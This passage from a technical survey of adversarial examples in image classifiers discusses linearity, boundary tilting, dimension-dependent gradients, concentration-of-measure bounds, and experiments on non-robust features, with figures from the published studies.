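| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1, after preprocessing | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST budgets are on the 0-to-1 scale. The budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, applies to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not comparable with a figure such as 8/255. The new attack was much faster than L-BFGS, but its MNIST perturbations were much larger than those of 2013. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an ℓ2 length of 7, about four times the 1.6 to 1.8 that L-BFGS needed for small networks.

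The move from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ came from an argument about pixel precision. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not change its answer when every entry of the perturbation is below 1/255, the smallest step an image file can record. This is an ℓ∞ limit because it applies to each entry separately. Their best-known example fits the argument, as it fools GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, with changes the size of that smallest step. Their limit for MNIST is more than sixty times larger, so they justified it differently, pointing out that the digits are essentially black and white and that people can still read them after such a change.

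The success of a one-step attack supports the linear account, and so does a transfer test by Goodfellow and colleagues. They made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to two simpler classifiers. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near stored patterns, did so 54.3% of the time. The RBF network also misclassified 55.4% of adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain all of the shared errors.

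### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, first object that the shift in the score means little unless it is compared with the score itself. They argue that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows, w·x also grows in proportion to d, so the ratio of shift to score stays constant.

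Whether the shift changes the sign of the score depends on how well the image lines up with the weights. Suppose every pixel in the example above has the value 0.5. If the weights have random signs, the score is typically about 0.28 in size, and a shift of 0.96 easily reverses it. If all the weights are positive, the score is 15.4, and the attacker has to change every pixel by 0.5 to bring it to zero. In general, the ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary of a linear classifier with no constant term is ‖x‖₂ times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between x and w. This value is near 1 when the directions are aligned, but typically around 1/√d when they are unrelated directions in d dimensions, so the boundary is then close.

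Tanay and Griffin tested their claim by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear support vector machine to separate 3s from 7s. The error was 2.7% at both sizes. To make the classifier mislabel 99% of test digits, they needed perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing these lengths by the square root of the number of pixels gives root-mean-square changes of 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so the attack was no less visible with 51 times as many pixels.

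They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the noisy half weights near zero and the other half roughly equal weights. Moving an image to the decision boundary turns its right half grey, so it also looks halfway between the classes to a person. This classifier is linear in 10,000 dimensions, so it refutes the statement by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient for adversarial examples. It does not refute the weaker claim that linear behaviour is a common cause.

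Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. For example, two classes might be centred at +1 and −1 on a first coordinate, while a second coordinate stays within 0.001 of zero for all the data. The score x₁ separates the classes with a boundary at distance 1 from each centre. The score x₁ + 10x₂ gives the same answers on nearly all the data, because 10x₂ never exceeds 0.01, but its boundary is only about 0.1 from each centre. The boundary has tilted towards the data along a direction in which the data barely vary. Tanay and Griffin calculated that, when the variance in the second direction is a millionth of that in the first, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the classifications, so accuracy on ordinary test images would hardly reveal the tilt.

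With a strong penalty on large weights, the support vector machine approached the classifier that assigns each image to the nearer class average, which is considered the least vulnerable. With a weak penalty, it overfitted by tilting its decision boundary. This agrees with the effect of the weight penalty on the linear classifiers of 2013. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes this tilt in deep networks, which would explain why the resulting perturbations stay closer to realistic images.

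Tilting is compatible with linear behaviour, since a tilted boundary can be flat. It offers a reason why the weights line up so poorly with the differences between classes. Tanay and Griffin think this reason is needed for deep networks in particular, because the perturbation that fools GoogLeNet looks like fine noise, whereas the one that fools a linear classifier on MNIST is visible and resembles an average 3 minus an average 7.

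### Gradients that grow with the image

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected the 2014 argument in a different way. The sum of |wᵢ| grows in proportion to d only if the weights keep their size as d increases. But standard practice is to initialise a unit's weights with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps signals from fading or exploding from layer to layer. Typical weights then shrink like 1/√d, so the largest shift at a fixed ℓ∞ budget grows like √d. Quadrupling the number of pixels, for example, halves the typical weight and doubles the largest shift instead of quadrupling it.

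They proved that this holds at initialisation for a wide range of ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of how the layers connect. The proof assumes that:

- the ReLU units block half of their inputs, independently of the weights;
- units form layers, and no path passes through the same layer twice;
- weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit;
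- weights in different layers are independent, and weights within a unit are uncorrelated.

The results on individual pixels also require every input to reach the output through the same pattern of layer sizes. The theorems do not cover residual networks, because their shortcut connections break the assumption about variances. Average pooling makes the gradients smaller. Starting with smaller weights would not help, because the signal would shrink toward zero in a deep network.

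As the input dimension d grows, the gradient's ℓ1 norm grows like √d, while its ℓ2 norm stays constant. These norms determine the damage from ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks respectively, so at a fixed budget the damage grows with image size under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues find the same √d growth in every norm because they increase the ℓ2 budget in proportion to √d, which keeps the typical change per pixel constant.

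The assumptions about weights may not hold after training, so they also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks of similar structure at each size. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Adversarial training weakened this dependence on image size and, when strong enough, removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. The attacks used an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fortieth of 8/255. A linear approximation is most accurate over short distances, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the larger budgets that most robustness tests use.

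This result differs from the one on enlarged MNIST digits because the two experiments used different classifiers. If an image contains k copies of each pixel, a classifier can give each copy 1/k of the original weight. This leaves the score, the sum of |wᵢ| and therefore the vulnerability to an ℓ∞ attack unchanged. Training a support vector machine tends to produce this even split because it penalises the sum of squared weights. The convolutional networks started from random weights that were too large for such a split, and ordinary training did not shrink them enough.

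### Theorems for random weights

A series of theorems since 2020 makes the linear argument precise for networks that have random weights and no training. Nearly all of them measure perturbations in ℓ2. The network outputs one number f(x), whose sign is its answer, and the input is scaled so that ‖x‖₂ = √d, which makes a typical entry about 1. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that three things then hold with high probability:

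- f(x) is of constant size, however large d is;
- the gradient of f has an ℓ2 length of constant size;
- the gradient barely changes within any distance much smaller than √d.

If f were exactly linear, a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂ along the gradient, in the direction opposite to the sign of f(x), would bring the output to zero, and a slightly longer step would reverse its sign. By the first two facts, this length is a constant. By the third, the gradient at x still describes f at the end of the step, so one step is enough. The ratio of the perturbation's length to the input's is of order 1/√d. Leaving out the constant factor, that is 1.8% for a 32 by 32 colour image and 0.26% for a 224 by 224 one. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues also found a single direction that reverses the output's sign for most inputs.

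Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. It gave the same distance up to logarithmic factors, but required the attacker to follow the gradient continuously. Their proof shows that the gradient stays large throughout the neighbourhood of x, but not that it keeps its direction. The theorem applies to any distribution of inputs, including ones for which a robust classifier exists, so the vulnerability comes from the network rather than the data.

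*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. The constants grow with depth, and some limit on depth is necessary because when the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function and has no adversarial examples. The earlier proofs also required widths below an exponential function of d, which left open whether extremely wide networks are safer. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed that limit. Its proof requires the function to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around x.

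Results for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, came later. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that these networks have adversarial examples, but the proof used the geometry of rotations instead of linearity and gave no way to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) showed that a single gradient step can again find them, with a perturbation whose relative size is again 1/√d, where d here counts all the input values.

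| Theorem | Random networks covered | Main conditions | How the attacker finds the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the last | Following the gradient continuously |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU or smooth units | Width below an exponential limit; ReLU networks also wider than d | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth; no exponential gaps between widths | One gradient step |
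| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, nearly any unit | No upper limit on width | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional, ReLU | Fixed depth; many input channels | Existence only |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth units but not ReLU | Fixed depth; many input channels; limited growth in width | One gradient step |

The channel conditions in the last two rows limit what the theorems imply for photographs. Both conditions require the number of values at each position to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the image size, but a colour photograph has three values per position at any size.

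These perturbations are also about as small as they could be. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) proves a matching lower bound for infinitely wide random networks. Up to logarithmic factors, the distance to the boundary is at least a constant in ℓ2 and of order 1/√d in ℓ∞. Since the input has an ℓ2 length of about √d and entries of about 1, both bounds are about 1/√d of the input's size in the corresponding norm. Relative to the size of the input, random networks are therefore about equally robust in the two norms. By contrast, one can usually travel a substantial fraction of the input's length in a fixed direction, chosen without reference to the network, without crossing a boundary.

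### From random weights to trained ones

An untrained network has learned nothing about the image, so its output is small compared with the change its gradient could produce over a distance of √d. Training could move the boundary from a distance of about 1 to a substantial fraction of √d, but it would have to increase the ratio of the output on real images to the length of the gradient by a factor of order √d. The theorems do not rule that out, and Bartlett and colleagues list whether trained networks remain nearly linear as an open question.

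*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies very wide two-layer networks trained in the "lazy" regime, where the network fits its data while each unit's weights move only a tiny distance from their random starting values. It proves that, even after this training, one gradient step of relative ℓ2 size about 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, reverses the network's answer, and that perturbations of this order make such networks fail on at least 90% of inputs. Adversarial training would not help if the weights stayed that close to their starting values.

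The theorem requires a width of at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width meets both conditions until d reaches about three million, so the proof does not directly cover networks for MNIST or CIFAR-10. In the experiments, however, robust accuracy fell sharply at perturbations of about the predicted size. It rose as the weights were allowed to move further from initialisation, which suggests that the result depends on the weights staying close to their initial values.

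In measurements, ordinary training did little to increase the distance between images and their adversarial examples. De Palma and colleagues found that these distances were very similar for random and trained networks on MNIST, and that training reduced them by roughly a factor of three on CIFAR-10. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, with each image scaled to an ℓ2 length of 28. For most images, they found an adversarial example within a few units.

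Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offer a possible reason. During training, their networks' input gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the gap widened in proportion to √d. They suggest that away from the training points a network tends to return to the gradients it had at initialisation.

Adversarial training can make networks less vulnerable than this starting point suggests. Goodfellow and colleagues added fast gradient sign examples to the training of a maxout network, and its error under that attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2%. However, Bubeck and colleagues, citing Mądry and colleagues, point out that networks trained against one-step attacks remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks. In such a network the loss must curve within the budget, because following the gradient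 at the original image no longer leads to the error. Networks can therefore still have adversarial examples after losing much of the near-linear behaviour that makes those examples easy to find.

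## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

The theorems about random weights concern one kind of classifier. Starting in 2018, several groups argued more broadly that every classifier has adversarial examples, because in thousands of dimensions almost all points lie close to any set of moderate size. They proved versions of this for data spread smoothly over a sphere or a cube. Photographs are not spread like that, and measurements on image datasets do not rule out classifiers far more robust than those trained so far.

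### Concentration of measure

The squared coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. For d = 3,072, that is 0.018. Each coordinate is the point's height above or below an equator, so nearly every point on the sphere lies within a few multiples of 0.018 of that equator. By symmetry, the same is true of any other equator.

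If the lower half of the sphere is enlarged to include every point within a distance of 0.05, it covers 52.5% of the sphere in three dimensions but about 99.7% in 3,072 dimensions. An isoperimetric inequality of Paul Lévy extends this to other shapes, because the half-sphere grows least when enlarged of all sets that cover half the sphere. So in 3,072 dimensions, any set that covers half the sphere, even one scattered in fragments, comes within 0.05 of nearly every point. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

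Much smaller sets also come close to most points. Among sets that cover 1% of the sphere, a cap is the farthest from the other points on average. A cap contains all points above a certain height in one direction, and for a 1% cap in d = 3,072 dimensions that height is only about 2.33/√d, or 0.042. A typical point has a height near zero, so it is about 0.042 from the cap, while two random points on the sphere are usually about 1.41 apart.

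### From errors to adversarial examples

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) applied this to classifiers by treating the misclassified points as the set. Their data lie on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier predicts which sphere a point comes from. They proved that the error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error for any model. With 1% errors on the inner sphere in 3,072 dimensions, this average is at most about 0.042. Raising it to 0.1 would require an error rate below about 1.5 in 100 million.

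Gilmer and colleagues also trained three networks on this task, ranging from a simple quadratic network to an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million weights. Error rate and distance were related in a similar way in all three, and they judged the decision boundaries to be well behaved given how many errors the networks made.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier exists for this task. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) notes that the two spheres are perfectly separable. A rule that checks whether a point's length exceeds 1.15 is always right, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its output. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a different robust classifier, using the distances between data points. It also reports that Gilmer and colleagues found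 it extremely difficult to train standard networks to be robust on the spheres in high dimension. Adversarial examples are therefore avoidable on this task, though networks trained in the usual way have them.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody extended the argument beyond spheres. Let h(α, ε) be the smallest share of the data that can lie within ε of a set containing a share α. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) restates their theorem that if a classifier has error rate α, at least a share h(α, ε) of the data lies within ε of an error. The theorem holds for any data and any norm, but it severely limits robustness only if h is large.

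Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi derived a lower bound on h for images by assuming that a generative model produces each image from a vector of independent Gaussian numbers and magnifies distances by at most a factor L. Half-spaces are the slowest-growing sets under a Gaussian distribution, so h(α, ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. If 5% of the generated images are errors, a step of length 2 in the Gaussian space can reach an error from at least 64% of the generated images, and a step of length 3.3 from at least 95%. The corresponding change to the image is at most L times as long. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, object that such results describe generated images, which may differ from real ones.

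### A theorem for images, and why the norm matters

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, worked with the cube of all possible images, in which every pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Their theorem covers any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, so at most one class can escape it. The proof has four steps:

1. The points that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half the cube.
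2. Enlarging that set by ε in ℓ2 makes it fill at least Φ(√(2π)·ε) of the cube, in any dimension.
3. Only the points left over are safe, meaning correctly classified and more than ε from a wrong answer.
4. If the class has a peak density of U, where U = 1 means an even spread over the cube, the probability that one of its images is safe is at most U times the leftover volume.

After simplifying, Shafahi and colleagues concluded that a random image of the class is misclassified or attackable with probability at least

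1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, this is about 93%. However, the simplification drops a factor of ½ from the exponent, so the inequality in step 2 supports only 89%. That is still a strong guarantee, because 0.5 is less than 1% of the longest diagonal of the 3,072-dimensional cube.

The same formula holds for ℓ∞ and every other p above 2, because a perturbation's ℓp norm is then never larger than its ℓ2 norm. But an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 would let the attacker turn every image into uniform grey. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the formula gives a lower bound of about −4, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative. The inequality in step 2 gives 53%, which is hardly an improvement, because at least 50% of a class's images are misclassified without any attack if the class is spread evenly over the cube and the classifier assigns at most half of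 the cube to it.

A better proof could not raise the bound much. Suppose a classifier checks whether one chosen pixel value is above 0.5. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change its answer only if that value is within 0.031 of 0.5, because changing the other 3,071 values has no effect. As a result, 53.1% of images are misclassified or attackable, which is almost exactly the bound. A classifier that checks whether the average of all the values is above 0.5 is much easier to attack. For evenly spread data, this average has a standard deviation of only 0.005, so shifting every value by 0.031 can change nearly any answer.

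Both classifiers are vulnerable in ℓ2. A perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.5 can push the single value across its threshold from any starting point. Spread evenly over all the values, a perturbation of the same size moves their average by 1.7 standard deviations. The ℓ∞ bound is weak because it must hold for every classifier, including one that looks at a single pixel.

Shafahi and colleagues point out that the ℓ∞ guarantee is much stronger on the sphere. The difference mostly comes from scale, since an ℓ∞ change of 0.05 on the sphere is almost three times the size of a typical coordinate.

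### Why photographs can escape

If U = 1, images in the class look like random noise. Real classes occupy a tiny part of the cube, which makes U enormous. If each of the 3,072 values in a colour image could vary over only half its range, the class would fill 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. With the exponent corrected, the bound would then stay negative until the ℓ2 budget reached about 26, which is nearly half the cube's longest diagonal and about fifty times a common test budget for such images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs also vary together, which confines the images to an even smaller part of the cube. If the images lie on a surface of lower dimension, U is infinite.

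Shafahi and colleagues discuss this loophole. As a partial answer, they suggest adding a little random noise to every image, so that the data fill some volume, and then applying the theorem to the noisy images. U would then be finite but could still be far too large for the bound to be informative.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small volume. They scale the data to lie inside a ball of radius 1. If some classifier is wrong or attackable within an ℓ2 distance ε on at most a share δ of the data, at least one class must have all but δ of its probability in a volume of at most C·exp(−dε), where d is the dimension and C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. The proof removes a layer of thickness ε from the class's region, because points in that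 layer are too close to the boundary to be safe. In high dimensions, that layer contains nearly all of the region's volume. For example, removing a layer of thickness 0.05 from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves only about 10⁻⁶⁸ of its volume.

Pal and colleagues also use the word "concentration" for this confinement, but it is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, which is most damaging when data are spread out evenly. Confinement alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could occupy the same small volume. A robust classifier exists if the classes' small volumes stay almost entirely separate when enlarged by 2ε.

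Pal and colleagues give an example with two classes on the sphere. Points in the first class lie at distances from a fixed point that are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1, and the second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class has no upper limit, so Shafahi's bound places no limit on robustness. A flat boundary between the classes is robust, since perturbations of up to 0.01 leave 90% of the first class and, in high dimensions, nearly all of the second correctly classified. Pal and colleagues infer from human vision that natural images may be confined in a similar way, but their theorem does not give a general method for finding a robust classifier.

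### Measuring the limit on real datasets

Whether concentration limits robustness on a real dataset depends on h, which researchers can estimate from samples. They choose an error rate, search for a set containing that share of the images, and count how many images lie within ε of it. If the data were concentrated, every such set would be close to nearly all the images, so finding one set that stays small when enlarged by ε shows that the data are not concentrated.

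Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues searched among unions of balls for ℓ2, and among the regions outside a union of boxes for ℓ∞. Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces, the sets on one side of a flat boundary. The ℓ∞ distance from a point to such a boundary is its score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, so they looked for directions in which the images vary a lot but this sum is small. On artificial Gaussian data, for which theory gives an exact answer of 84.13%, their method found 84.18%. The earlier method found only sets that covered all of the data once enlarged.

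| Dataset and norm | Budget | Images in the error set | Images within the budget of it | Robust accuracy still possible | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 5.9% | 18.1% | 81.9% | Mahloujifar and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 5.2% | 6.3% | 93.7% | Prescott and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.49 | 5.1% | 5.8% | 94.2% | Mahloujifar and colleagues |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 1.2% | 7.2% | 92.8% | Mahloujifar and colleagues |
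| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 1.3% | 1.8% | 98.2% | Prescott and colleagues |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.5 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 97.9% | Mahloujifar and colleagues |

Both groups assumed an error rate of at least 5% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for MNIST, roughly what the best classifiers achieved. Prescott and colleagues tested only ℓ∞, so the ℓ2 figures come from the earlier search. In either norm, concentration lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point beyond the assumed errors.

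Trained networks do much worse. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks on CIFAR-10 misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images and 53% of images under attack at ℓ∞ 8/255. Even the weaker search found a set that grew from 14.2% of the images to only 29.2% at that budget. For MNIST, the same search had made Mądry's network appear close to the limit, with 10.7% errors under attack against a possible 8.3%. The half-space search found a set that grew to only 1.8%, so the network was further from the limit than it had appeared.

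These figures show that the geometry permits a robust classifier, but they don't show that anyone could train one. The classifier they imply is right everywhere except on the chosen set, and building it would require knowing all the correct labels. Prescott and colleagues say that it may not be learnable.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, make this objection more specific. When two classes form Gaussian clusters, the error set that grows least is a half-space far from the boundary between them, where any sensible classifier would be right. Real classifiers, however, tend to make mistakes on ambiguous images. To measure ambiguity, Zhang and Evans used a dataset in which many people had labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An image's score is 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the largest share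 who chose any other label. It is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label and 2 when everyone agrees on a different one. The average score was below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the errors of leading robust networks.

They then searched only for error sets with an average score of at least 0.17. At ℓ∞ 8/255 and an error rate of 8%, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66% with about the same error rate, so ambiguous images might account for a third of the gap between 66% and 90%. The true limit may be higher than 82%, because the search was greedy and may have missed better sets, and because the threshold of 0.17 comes from the mistakes of existing networks, which a better classifier need not repeat.

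### Dimension or complexity?

Higher dimension need not make images harder to classify robustly, although networks for large photographs are easier to fool than networks for small digits. Shafahi and colleagues isolated the effect of dimension by replacing each MNIST pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. They proved that the best achievable robustness in ℓ2 then grows by exactly a factor of b, as do the ℓ2 norms of the images. This holds because copying or averaging pixels turns a classifier for either size into one for the other.

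Ordinarily trained networks nevertheless became more vulnerable as the images grew. Adversarial training removed this difference. The curve of errors against ℓ2 budget then widened in proportion to the images' side length, doubling in width from 28 by 28 to 56 by 56 and again to 112 by 112. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that strong adversarial training removed the effect of image size on enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

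Shafahi and colleagues then compared the 56 by 56 digits, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes, but the networks for CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, so dimension cannot explain the difference. They suggest that photographs are more varied than digits, which lowers the peak density U and makes the theoretical limit stricter. This is a conjecture, because they did not measure U, and the later searches found limits on CIFAR-10 far above the robustness that networks achieve. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability ill-posed, because the limit depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the norm.

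### Networks compared with the best possible classifier

High dimension does explain why a classifier can withstand heavy random noise and still fail under a weak attack. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derived this for linear and quadratic classifiers. Random changes mostly cancel out, as they did for the linear score earlier. If a flat boundary lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from an image with 3,072 values, Gaussian noise eleven times that long crosses it only about three times in ten million. Good and bad classifiers both show this gap between noise and attack, so it does not show that a more distant boundary is impossible. The 2015 paper attributes adversarial vulnerability to classifiers that are too inflexible for their task.

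In February 2026 the University of Iowa (2026) announced mathematical evidence that deep networks are "fundamentally limited" on high-dimensional data. The underlying study, *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural network classifiers* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), shows that a network may tolerate only about 1/√d of the ℓ2 perturbation that the best classifier tolerates. This result describes a shortcoming of networks, and the theorems behind it depend on a more robust classifier being available.

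In one of the theorems, each data point is made by adding or subtracting d random vectors, each about √d long. The label is the sign of the last vector. Points with different labels are at least a constant times √d apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest data point tolerates perturbations of that order. A linear network that outputs exactly +1 or −1 for every point has to ignore the other d − 1 vectors, since their signs vary freely. It can use only the part of the last vector that is perpendicular to all of them, which typically has length about 1. An attacker has to reverse only that part, so the length of the perturbation needed does not grow with d. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression.

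Most of their theorems assume linear networks with such exact outputs, and the one for nonlinear networks holds only approximately, for small changes around a single point. They tested only a few real images. For five handwritten 7s, they erased enough of the upper-left stroke to make a 1 and took half the ℓ2 distance between the two images as the change that would mislead a person. The attacks needed between 25% and 82% of that distance, whereas 1/√d would be about 4%. For four ImageNet photographs of spaniels, the attacks needed 6% to 7% of half the distance to the nearest photograph of an Afghan hound. Half that distance is a poor estimate of the change needed to mislead the best possible classifier, because the halfway point between two photographs is just one superimposed on the other, and no one knows how far an image of a spaniel has to change before the best classifier should call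 it a hound.

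## Do networks rely on real but fragile patterns in the data?

Networks rely on such patterns to some extent. In 2019 a team at MIT proposed that images contain faint patterns that predict the class, and that an attacker can reverse these patterns with a change too small to see. Networks learn them because they improve accuracy. This would help explain why networks are far less robust than real datasets permit, since ordinary training doesn't penalize the use of such patterns. Experiments support this explanation for part of the vulnerability, but some adversarial examples involve no such pattern.

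### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

- **Useful features:** E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so the feature tends to have the same sign as the label.
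- **Robustly useful features:** E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, so the feature still tends to agree with the label after the worst allowed perturbation.
- **Useful, non-robust features:** the first condition holds, but the second fails even for γ = 0.

Suppose that each input belongs to a class y, either +1 or −1, and consists of two numbers. The first has a mean of y and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign gives the right class 84% of the time. The second has a mean of only 0.1y but a standard deviation of 0.02, so its sign is almost never wrong. When y = +1, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can lower the first number's mean from 1 to 0.5, and its sign is still right 69% of the time. The same budget can instead lower the second number's mean from 0.1 to −0.4, which makes its sign almost always wrong. The first number is therefore a robust feature and the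 second a non-robust one. With a budget of 0.05 both would be robust, so the distinction depends on the budget as well as the norm.

### Training on robustified images

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10:

1. They adversarially trained a network at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and treated the outputs of its second-to-last layer as its features.
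2. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random.
3. They altered this second image by gradient descent until the robust network's features for it were close to those for x.
4. They gave the result the label of x and trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way.

Because the starting image is random, any pattern left over from it is unrelated to the new label. A second set, built the same way from the features of a standard network, served as a control.

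| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Matched to the robust network | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Matched to the standard network | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The third network never saw an attack during training but still became considerably more robust, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as on the training method. The gain is much smaller than from adversarial training, however, and it is sensitive to the details of the experiment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and measured 18.9% accuracy at ℓ2 0.5 and 12.4% at ℓ∞ 4/255. Without the usual random flips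 and crops of the training images, the ℓ2 accuracy was only 8.2%.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network and chose a wrong target class for each training image. They perturbed the image until the network assigned it to that class, then labeled it as that class. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

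They chose the target classes in two ways. With random relabelling, each image gets a random class. With fixed relabelling, each class becomes the next one on the list, so every cat, for example, gets the label "deer". Restricted ImageNet, the second dataset in the table, groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad kinds of animal.

| Labels in the training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 (ℓ2 0.5) | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet (ℓ2 3) |
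|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. To a person, the cats in the fixed set are mislabelled as deer, and anyone who learned from them would call every ordinary cat a deer and score close to zero. The perturbations change each pixel value by about two of 256 brightness levels on average, and the test images are not perturbed. The network can only have learned to recognise deer from the faint patterns that the attack added to pictures of cats, so those patterns must also help to identify ordinary deer.

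Part of the result for random labels has a simpler explanation. Goh (2019) observed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that a small perturbation can also nudge a robust feature slightly towards the target class. Random labels are otherwise unrelated to the robust features, so a classifier can learn from this nudge. A linear classifier using only ten robust features reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images after training on the randomly relabelled set. After training on the fixed set, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, because the robust features in that set consistently point to the wrong class. The lower figure of 43.7% is therefore the stronger evidence.

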